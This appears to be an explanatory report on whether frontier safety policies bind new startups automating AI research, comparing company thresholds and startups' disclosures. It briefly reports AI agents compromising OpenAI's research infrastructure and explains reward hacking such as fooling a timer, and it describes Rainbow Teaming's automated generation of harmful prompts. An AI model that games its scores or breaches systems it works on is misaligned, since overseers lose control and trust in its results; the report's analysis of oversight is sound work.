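# Do voluntary frontier safety commitments reach new startups pursuing automated AI research?

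## Automated AI research and how a safety rule comes to cover a company

In automated AI research, AI systems propose, run and judge the experiments that improve AI systems, while people do a shrinking share of the work. The largest AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already do part of their research this way. Since 2024, investors have also put hundreds of millions of dollars at a time into startups with the same aim, most of which have little or no revenue. Safety rules for advanced AI took shape mainly around the large developers. Whether they also bind a small laboratory that sells nothing depends on details such as who signed a pledge or how much computation a training run used.

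### How companies build a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the arithmetic that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training is the search for good values of the parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs the network on an enormous quantity of text and code. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the training program measures the error. The usual measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue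 almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet very good at completing tasks.

Reinforcement learning fixes much of that. The developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a program until its tests pass, scores many attempts at each, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score can come from an automatic test, a person or another model. This stage did a lot to turn chatbots into agents, meaning models that run programs, read the results and continue for hours without further instructions from a person.

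Real training doesn't divide neatly into two stages. The research group Epoch AI considered sorting tasks by stage in its list of AI research tasks, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), but decided against it, partly because tasks like writing experiment code would appear in every stage. All of this work uses computation, though, which rule-writers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), and several rules start to apply at a certain number of FLOP.

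Before a large training run, researchers run many smaller experiments to decide which data, network designs and scoring methods to use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of work inside the company, much of this effort goes toward getting one new improvement into a core model. Someone has to design the improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale and catch the bugs, and a failure at any step can delay the others.

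### The research loop

The simplest automated version of this work fits on one page of code, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a recipe for it. An agent starts with a script that trains a small model, proposes a change, such as a different network design, and edits the script. It runs the training for a fixed number of minutes, so that no single bad idea can use up the budget, then measures the model's score on a validation test. The agent keeps the change if the score went up and restores the old script if it went down. Either way, it logs the idea, the result and its reasoning, and uses that log to make its next proposal.

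The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running a loop like this for two days. Fortune (2026) reported that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the training time. This success rate of under 3% would be poor for a human researcher, but it hardly matters when each attempt takes a few minutes of computing. The same 20 changes made a larger, though still fairly small, model train 11% faster.

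Inside a company the loop has more parts. Epoch AI divides it into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides the work more coarsely, between engineers and scientists. Engineers write the code, watch the runs and fix what breaks, while scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get the computing power.

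Agents have advanced furthest in engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged in May 2026. Agents can also propose experiments, at least once someone else has framed the problem. In one Anthropic project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

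Judging results is harder to classify because it covers two different jobs. A few lines of code can judge results by a single number, as in Karpathy's loop. When nobody has chosen a measure in advance, agents still do badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

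Who does the judging also matters because candidate improvements are now easy to produce but hard to verify. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* illustrates this with an experiment in which systems rated themselves as improving while independent tests showed that many were not. A loop that evaluates its own changes can continue in the wrong direction for a long time. The natural remedy is to keep some of the tests where the loop cannot access them.

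### Bounded improvement and recursive self-improvement

Karpathy's agent made another model train faster. The improvement was bounded because the same model ran all 700 experiments and got no better at finding speedups. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better successor, which then does the same. To make his experiment recursive, Karpathy would have had to apply the discoveries to the agent's own model, use the improved model to run the next 700 experiments, and keep repeating the process.

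The idea dates to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and predicted an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Present evidence falls well short of this prediction. Wen (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, warns that repeated optimization alone does not amount to recursive improvement. Existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but nobody has yet established that this loop reliably speeds up.

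A little arithmetic shows why the human share of the work matters so much here. Suppose agents take over a fraction *p* of the research and do that part *s* times faster, while people do the remainder at the old speed. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If agents do 90% of the work (*p* = 0.9) 100 times faster (*s* = 100), research goes about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only ten times faster, because people would still do the remaining tenth at their usual pace. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which Toner and colleagues describe as one way automation could stay manageable. The limit rises as *p* approaches 1, so a company that automates the last few human tasks, mostly choosing and judging, may speed up its research far more than it did by automating the coding.

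People disagree on how much automation the term requires. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The British government's AI Security Institute also uses it in its November 2026 *Technical primer* to mean full automation with no human intervention. The wider sense, in which the AI system only has to help, suits a discussion of safety rules better, because a company can automate much of its AI research while people still choose the problems.

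This vagueness is a problem for anyone drafting a law. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguishes a bounded improvement from an improvement to the process that generates further improvements, and then asks about cases in between, such as a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or one whose agent also runs the experiments and selects the best results. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition. That seems right, since a small change in wording could determine whether a ban covers much of the industry.

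### From company promises to law

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, a name people often use for all such policies, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

Voluntary safety commitments came before the laws. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. A group of companies made joint commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law on frontier developers in January 2026.

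Part of the reason is that a company can adopt a policy as soon as its management agrees, whereas a legislature has to define its terms and find a majority. In 2023 there were also few settled tests for dangerous capabilities that a statute could refer to, and many of the people who could devise them worked at the companies, where they had access to the models they would need to test. Promises suited the companies too, because they could rewrite them if they became inconvenient.

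Voluntary commitments on automated AI research have barely begun to turn into law. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily, and that the early transparency laws do not focus on automated research. The think tank IFP wants Congress to legislate for transparency in this area.

### Four questions and an invented company

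Example Labs is a hypothetical company in San Francisco with 30 staff, $650 million from investors, no revenue and no product. It rents its chips from a cloud provider, and its agents run experiments day and night on how to train better models. It has not disclosed how much computation it has used. Companies of this type do exist. In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reported that Richard Socher, the head of You.com, was raising hundreds of millions of dollars for a startup in this field.

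Whether a particular safety rule binds Example Labs is easier to answer as four questions, about the rule's scope, trigger, content and enforcement.

A safety rule can cover a company by naming it or by defining a class it belongs to. A pledge binds only the companies that signed it, so if Example Labs never signed, no research it does will bring it under the pledge. A supplier's terms of use bind the customers who accepted them. A law usually defines a class, such as developers of a certain kind of model, and someone then has to check whether a company fits the definition. Example Labs' small size matters only if the definition mentions size.

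A company can fit a rule's definition and still have no duties under it, because it has not yet met the condition that triggers them. The trigger might be a training run above a certain number of FLOP, annual revenue above a certain sum, the release of a model, or a worrying test result. Example Labs has no revenue; its $650 million came from investors and does not count. An outsider can estimate how much computation that budget would buy, but cannot tell from the estimate whether the company has crossed a given threshold. Most real startups of this kind disclose no more than Example Labs does. The claim that the law does not apply to them therefore often combines a reading of the law with a guess about the company, and should be stated with that uncertainty.

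The content of the duty also matters, especially whether it covers research inside the company or only released products. This is less important for a firm that ships everything it makes, but it is almost the whole issue for Example Labs. If a rule requires safety tests only before release, the company could run an untested model for years, and use it to build the next one, without breaking the rule. Developers call this internal use, and Toner and colleagues report that developers already commonly use new models for AI research before releasing them to the public.

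OpenAI's summer of 2026 illustrates what can go wrong inside a laboratory and what a duty covering internal use looks like in practice. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. On August 7, it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, as defined by the Preparedness Framework, and it restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by another 59.2%, but work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. The restriction therefore reduced computing for Astra, while total research computing in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed barely changed.

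OpenAI was applying its own policy to itself, which raises the question of whether anyone else can check compliance or punish violations. Lorica discusses a proposal to require laboratories to evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors, and asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had passed. A laboratory's own word may not be enough. Checking requires someone with access, perhaps a regulator who can demand documents, an independent tester, or a legally protected whistleblower within the laboratory.

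Example Labs is hard to punish because it has no customers who might leave and no product for a regulator to take off the market. A fine set by law purely as a share of turnover would be zero. But the company cannot do without its investors' money and its rented chips, so its investors and chip providers may be best placed to penalize it, if their contracts include a safety condition.

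## The startups, their resources and their published safety policies

Recursive Superintelligence is a real startup that closely resembles Example Labs. Richard Socher was raising money for it in January 2026, and it launched publicly that May with fewer than 30 employees, $650 million from investors and no product. In July it agreed to rent its computing power from Amazon. Two other companies with the same aim, Discovery Loop and Mirendil, have since raised about $1.2 billion each. Web searches in early December 2026 turned up no frontier safety policy from any of the three.

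### Who the new entrants are

A new entrant in automated AI research is a company founded since 2024 with large funding, little or no revenue, and a stated aim of having AI systems do the research. Many well-funded young labs meet every condition except the last. AMI Labs, the startup of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, raised a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026, four months after its founding, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). But it works on world models, which predict how an environment will change, rather than on automating AI research. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence have also raised large sums, but each counts as a new entrant only to the extent that it aims to automate AI research.

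Ricursive Intelligence, whose name differs from Recursive's by one letter, probably belongs among the startups pursuing automated AI research. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the company's goal as similar to Recursive's and puts its valuation at $4 billion.

Socher founded Recursive with seven other researchers from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Star's article described Recursive as six months old in May 2026, while The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) gave its age as four months, so the founders must have started it between November 2025 and January 2026. The lead investors were Greycroft and GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet. They valued Recursive at $4.65 billion. The chipmakers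 Nvidia and AMD also invested.

Recursive plans to automate AI research first and then apply the method to other sciences, including drug discovery. Socher expects this to take years. The company's early roadmap, as The Next Web described it, was faster and included a "Level 1" autonomous training system with a public launch in mid-2026. Recursive published its first benchmark results that summer. On July 28, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would run its research system on Amazon Web Services under a multi-year agreement worth $410 million, but did not mention any product for sale.

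That contract is worth 63% of all the money Recursive had raised. Neither company has said how many years or chips it covers, so outsiders can't work out the yearly spending, and Recursive may intend to pay for the later years with money it hasn't raised yet. Still, for a company of 30 people, a contract this large suggests that most of the spending will go on computers.

Discovery Loop is younger and better funded. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals founded it in August 2026 after leaving Google, where they had built much of the company's computing infrastructure and helped lead work on its Gemini models. On December 2, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion and employed 43 people, or about $28 million per person. A seed round, a startup's first substantial funding, normally totals a few million dollars. The company did not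 disclose a valuation, but Stanciuc notes that Business Insider had reported talks in August at around $10 billion.

The founders intend to automate the whole research loop. In August, Discovery Loop said on its home page that it would start with machine learning research and be its own first customer. By December, its agents were already working on the company's models and infrastructure, among other things. Dean reported more than 5,000 of these "automated improvement loops" and wrote, "It's early, but we're starting to close the loop." That averages about 40 loops a day since the launch. Karpathy's single agent ran 350 experiments a day, but the comparison isn't very informative because Dean did not define a loop, which might be a five-minute test or a week of training.

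Outsiders had trouble tracking even the company's headcount. In mid-November the forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026) could identify 11 to 14 employees besides the four founders, and considered even that fast growth, since Safe Superintelligence had taken nearly a year to reach 20 staff. Less than three weeks later, Dean gave a figure of 43. Some of those people may have joined in between, but FutureSearch probably also missed many. Headcount is one of the easier things to learn about a startup, since employees tend to announce new jobs on LinkedIn, where training runs don't appear.

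In December 2025, Mirendil's founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic, which has a safety policy (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). Neyshabur had co-led a team there that wanted to build an AI scientist, and Mehta had started an effort to automate AI research and development. In June 2026, Mirendil announced $200 million in seed funding at a $1 billion valuation.

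Less than five months later, on November 12, Mirendil announced that it had raised another $1 billion from investors including Kleiner Perkins, Clearlake Capital and Google. It gave no valuation (Rojas, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, 2026), but the Wall Street Journal put it at $5 billion, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Google is both a part-owner of Mirendil and a supplier. In August, Mirendil had signed a multi-year computing deal with Google Cloud, worth more than $100 million according to Enterprise DNA (2026). At the time, Mirendil had raised $200 million in total.

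Mirendil wants to sell the research loop, while Recursive and Discovery Loop want to run it themselves, at least at first. Dina gives the example of a university biology laboratory that could build a model for finding drug targets without employing a machine learning team. If this works, Mirendil's customers will become AI developers too, and a safety policy that covered only Mirendil's own models would not cover what those customers build.

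| | Recursive | Discovery Loop | Mirendil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2025 to January 2026 | August 2026 | 2026 |
| Offices | San Francisco and London | Palo Alto | San Francisco |
| Legal form | No statement found | Public benefit corporation | Corporation (Mirendil Inc.) |
| Place of incorporation | None found | None found | None found |
| Funding | $650 million | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion over two rounds |
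| Valuation | $4.65 billion | Undisclosed; talks at about $10 billion in August | Undisclosed; reportedly $5 billion |
| Cloud contract | Amazon, $410 million over several years | No figure found | Google, over $100 million over several years |
| Staff | Under 30 in May 2026 | 43 in December 2026 | No figure found |
| Product | None in May 2026 | None in mid-November 2026 | Fern, in private beta |
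| Revenue | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found |
| Trains models from scratch | Undisclosed | Develops its own models; starting point undisclosed | Yes, at least one |
| Safety policy | None found on December 6, 2026 | None found on December 6, 2026 | None found in December 2026 |

Some of the table's entries come from third parties. Radical Ventures' *Our Investment in Discovery Loop* places the team in Palo Alto, and SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* gives Mirendil's legal name. The office locations don't show where the companies are incorporated, since many Californian startups incorporate in Delaware.

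### Products, revenue and models

These companies probably have little or no revenue, though this is an inference from how little they sell. FutureSearch found no commercial product or named customer at Discovery Loop in mid-November. Dean has since mentioned sharing early results with "a small group of companies", without saying whether they pay. Mirendil had no product when it launched in June. The jobs site Simplify now lists one, Fern, which handles the training logs and other records that AI research produces, but only selected users have access to it. Any income from a private beta is likely to be small compared with the $1.2 billion from investors.

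It is harder to tell whether the companies train their own models from scratch, and the answer matters for any rule that counts training computation. Training from scratch means starting with random parameters and paying for all of pretraining. A company could instead download a model whose parameters another developer has published and train it further, which costs far less. Or it could rent access to a model such as Claude and never train anything large. It might then use a huge amount of computing to run agents continuously while its training FLOP stayed low.

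Mirendil is the clearest case of a startup that has done pretraining. In October 2026 it published a report on Mirendil-Base, a coding model it had trained from scratch. One researcher directed the project and, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, while agents ran the experiments. The project doesn't show how large Mirendil's biggest training run has been.

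Discovery Loop seems both to use other companies' models and to build its own. Its August home page mentioned "utilizing frontier AI models", and a company a few days old can't have trained one, so it presumably meant to start with someone else's. In the launch thread that Jacobs and Dean republished for Radical Ventures, Dean said the team would also start building its own AI models, and the December post refers to agents improving "our models". These could be new models or adapted versions of existing ones.

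Recursive has disclosed the least, but Socher's definition of its goal suggests that the company will eventually have to pretrain its own models to reach it. In a July 2026 talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said that true recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires an AI system that has access to everything from its pretraining to its reinforcement learning and the software around the model, and that then updates all of it in the next version of itself. A company can't do this with a rented model, because the supplier controls the pretraining. Recursive may not have started pretraining yet. The results Socher presented came from a system improving small models and pieces of code, and he told the audience that this was "not actual RSI".

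### What the companies have published about safety

A frontier safety policy has to commit a company to particular tests and to a response if those tests find something dangerous. The startups have published little that meets this standard.

Dean's December post covers hiring, infrastructure, investors and 5,000 improvement loops but doesn't mention safety. The menu on Discovery Loop's website links to pages on its approach, mission, team, blog and jobs, and the footer links to a privacy policy and terms of use. The closest the site comes to a safety statement is a line on the home page about building AI that acts as "a deeply positive, empowering force for humanity". In November, FutureSearch reported finding no formal safety framework and no public hiring for safety work. A web search on December 6, 2026 found no safety policy either.

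The company's legal form offers only a little more protection. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests, which gives them legal cover if they give up profit for caution. But Dean describes the company's aim as bringing the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster". If the charter says something similar, the directors could pursue the stated benefit by speeding up.

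Discovery Loop is four months old, but it was running automated experiments on its own models within weeks. A startup with no product might reasonably put off writing a safety policy until it has a model dangerous enough to need one, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, took more than two and a half years to publish its first. Still, writing down who may stop an experiment, and on what grounds, would have been less work than building a file system and a cluster scheduler, which Discovery Loop did in a matter of days.

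The headline of Wright (2026) summarizes Mirendil's public position: *Don't Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil*. Searches in December 2026 found no safety policy from the company. Its October report on Mirendil-Base is the closest thing to model documentation that any of the three startups has produced. The report is relevant to oversight because it describes a person deciding which results to believe, but that person was guarding against bad research, and a dangerous capability can also appear in a well-run experiment.

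Recursive has published the most about safety. In May 2026 its home page read, "Throughout, we will prioritize safety," followed by a sentence about maximizing benefits while reducing risks. The company's standard description of itself, which Amazon reproduced in July, says that its AI runs experiments on how to "safely improve itself". Searches on December 6, 2026 found no formal safety policy from the company. Two of the founders have explained their thinking at some length, but their explanations don't agree.

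### How Recursive's founders approach safety

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and a co-founder of Recursive, writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the dangers of superintelligence. He also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that called for humanity to prioritize AI safety. He gives three reasons for building self-improving AI anyway. He expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases, to outweigh the risks. He believes somebody will build it in any case, so people who care about safety should be among those who do. He also thinks the same automated methods can make AI safer.

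The second reason, that self-improving AI is inevitable, is the weakest as a guide to conduct. Even if that is true, it still matters when the technology arrives and how carefully its builders test it, and a startup with $650 million may bring the date forward. Clune does not claim otherwise, but inevitability is a better argument for joining the field than for behaving in any particular way once there.

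The third reason has published research behind it. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and Clune points to several ways of automating it that he and others at Recursive have worked on. The best known is Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues described in 2024. It keeps a grid of hostile prompts, sorted by type of harm, such as fraud or violence, and by style of attack, such as role play. A language model rewrites a prompt from the grid to fit another cell. The program sends the new prompt to the model under test, and a third model judges whether the answer is more harmful than the one the cell's current prompt produced. If it is, the new prompt replaces the current one. After many rounds, the grid holds a varied collection of prompts that draw harmful answers, and the developer can train the model to refuse them.

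An automated attacker is attractive to a company like Recursive because it can run again after every change, whereas people can't write tests by hand for a system that changes many times a day. GV, an investor in Recursive, mentions rainbow teaming as one of the founders' credentials in *Recursive Superintelligence*.

The method also has limits. Somebody has to choose the axes of the grid, and the program won't look for a type of harm that has no cell. The judge is itself a model, so any harm it fails to recognize will pass. Both problems get worse with the open-ended algorithms that Recursive favors, which seek out new problems and are valued for producing surprises. Clune co-wrote a 2020 paper on the tension between control and creativity in such systems.

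Red-teaming also doesn't determine what Recursive will do after a bad result. Clune writes that the company will prioritize safety and alignment and "scale those efforts as needed", but the company alone decides what is needed. It has not named a capability that would make it pause its automated research loop, or a person with the authority to pause it.

Socher is much less worried. In an interview with Thought Economics, he questioned why greater intelligence should make a machine want to kill people, and argued that several superintelligences would push the net risk of catastrophe toward zero. He reasons that attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to be right every time. But if a system has a fixed number of weak points and AI makes the cost of attacking each one very small, the defender can attack its own system at every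 point for a small total cost and close each hole before an enemy finds it.

The argument works better for finding weaknesses than for fixing them. If repairing each weak point costs *f*, the defender spends *n*(*c* + *f*) in total, and cheaper attacks reduce only *c*. In software, *f* may also be small, but Socher's own example is an engineered virus, which he would counter with a "super vaccine". AI might design the vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make it, and billions of people would have to take it while the virus spread. He also assumes that the number of weak points stays fixed, which is doubtful for a system that keeps rewriting itself.

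More importantly for a laboratory, this argument is mostly about outsiders who misuse AI and barely covers a company's own agents going wrong during research. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 did not have to intend to kill anyone to cause serious trouble.

One founder of Recursive writes of "tremendous risks" and another is very optimistic, and nothing public shows whose view prevails when an experiment looks doubtful. This could matter in practice fairly soon. Clune told Der Spiegel that he sees about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*). Schlak adds that the founders remain guarded about exactly how the company is proceeding.

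Socher has described one concrete check. When Recursive's system wrote faster programs for Nvidia's chips, the company worked with Nvidia to rule out reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without really doing the task, for example by fooling the timer. Socher said the results held up. Involving another company was good practice, although Nvidia is also one of Recursive's investors. The check established that the programs were as fast as they seemed. Recursive has not published a test of whether the system that wrote them had any dangerous capabilities, which this check did not cover.

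## Safety policies that AI companies write for themselves

Recursive had Nvidia check its fast chip programs, but no published policy required the check or set out what would happen if the programs failed it. A frontier safety policy specifies in advance which checks a company must make and what it will do if one fails. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits the idea to METR's own 2023 proposal. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The best-known policies are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where many of the new startups' founders used to work.

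### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

A company first names a capability that could cause severe harm and sets a threshold, the level at which the harm becomes realistic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The company then tests its models. If one has reached the threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's parameters. Under a strict policy, it must stop if the safeguards aren't ready.

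A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, so evaluators try to get a model's best performance, for example by sampling many answers and keeping the best one. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests from the first year of its safety policy had left out basic techniques of this kind.

Automated AI research could cause harm months before any release, because the company itself is the main user. The danger from weapons comes mostly from customers or thieves, and a company can do much of the safety work shortly before release. Anthropic also fears that faster AI research could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

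### How the three companies define the threshold

Anthropic's models meet its threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers for at most five times what those employees cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

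In the policy's example of doubling, a developer in a normal year uses 3 times as much computation and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if the developer gains about 81 times in a single year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude that it can if an agent outperformed human research scientists, or if developing a new generation of models took a fifth as long as it did in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months.

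Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also has two levels. Rijo (2026) quotes both in *Google raises security to level 2+*. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

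The companies' thresholds would therefore take effect at different points. OpenAI's top level requires roughly a fivefold speedup and Anthropic's a twofold one, although they measure from different baselines. Google gives no number, but its automation level could be reached first, since replacing one team is easier than replacing a whole research staff.

### What has to follow

Once Anthropic meets its threshold, it plans to take several measures, none of which involves a halt, regardless of what its competitors do. It will fund ambitious security research and systematically assess its models' behavior. It will also log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". It will report on all this and have at least one disinterested outsider review the reports.

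The policy also says that any developer at this point should be able to show, among other things, that even its chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this to the industry but says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendation alone.

OpenAI's framework is stricter as written. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. If the Critical rating is for self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the framework never defines these safeguards. OpenAI could therefore end the halt by writing the standard itself. According to the critique,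 outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but no one outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement.

OpenAI has paused training, though over hacking rather than self-improvement. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in November, lists tests for High self-improvement but has no section of tests for Critical self-improvement, although its biology and cybersecurity chapters have sections for the Critical level.

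At Google, a model that reaches a threshold needs a safety case, a detailed analysis showing that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google used to require one only before an external launch, but in September 2025 it extended the practice to large-scale internal use of models that reach the research thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025). This extension matters most for a company automating its own research.

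### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to apply these definitions. In February, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. By August, models were scoring so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's next report. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in measuring publicly available models.

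Without useful tests, the debate was about the pace of progress. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's own example, that would mean a gain of about 76 times in a year, instead of 81 times at a factor of 2, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it.

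On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

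Basing decisions on a forecast makes sense, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that produced it is already done. But outsiders can't easily check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

The effect of the decision is also unclear. Anthropic must get outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. It has not named such a model, so it could argue that this requirement does not apply yet. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

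### Changes since 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. The lower threshold, meant as an earlier warning, was a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. By February 2026, the company reported that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out this level, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. Its current policy has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic writes there that adding an earlier, more easily measured one may be sensible.

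The larger change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version had allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or had the required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

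*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary, accuses the company of abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. An Anthropic employee replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was always free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The employee is right, but also concedes the main weakness of a voluntary policy. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it was in a race with competitors, which is when the promise was most valuable.

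Two later revisions narrowed the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that doubling referred to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In July, it added that it would not count the threshold as met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It explained that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had proven difficult to put into practice. Four months later, Anthropic declared the narrower threshold met.

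Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing policy proposals on the speed of AI development.

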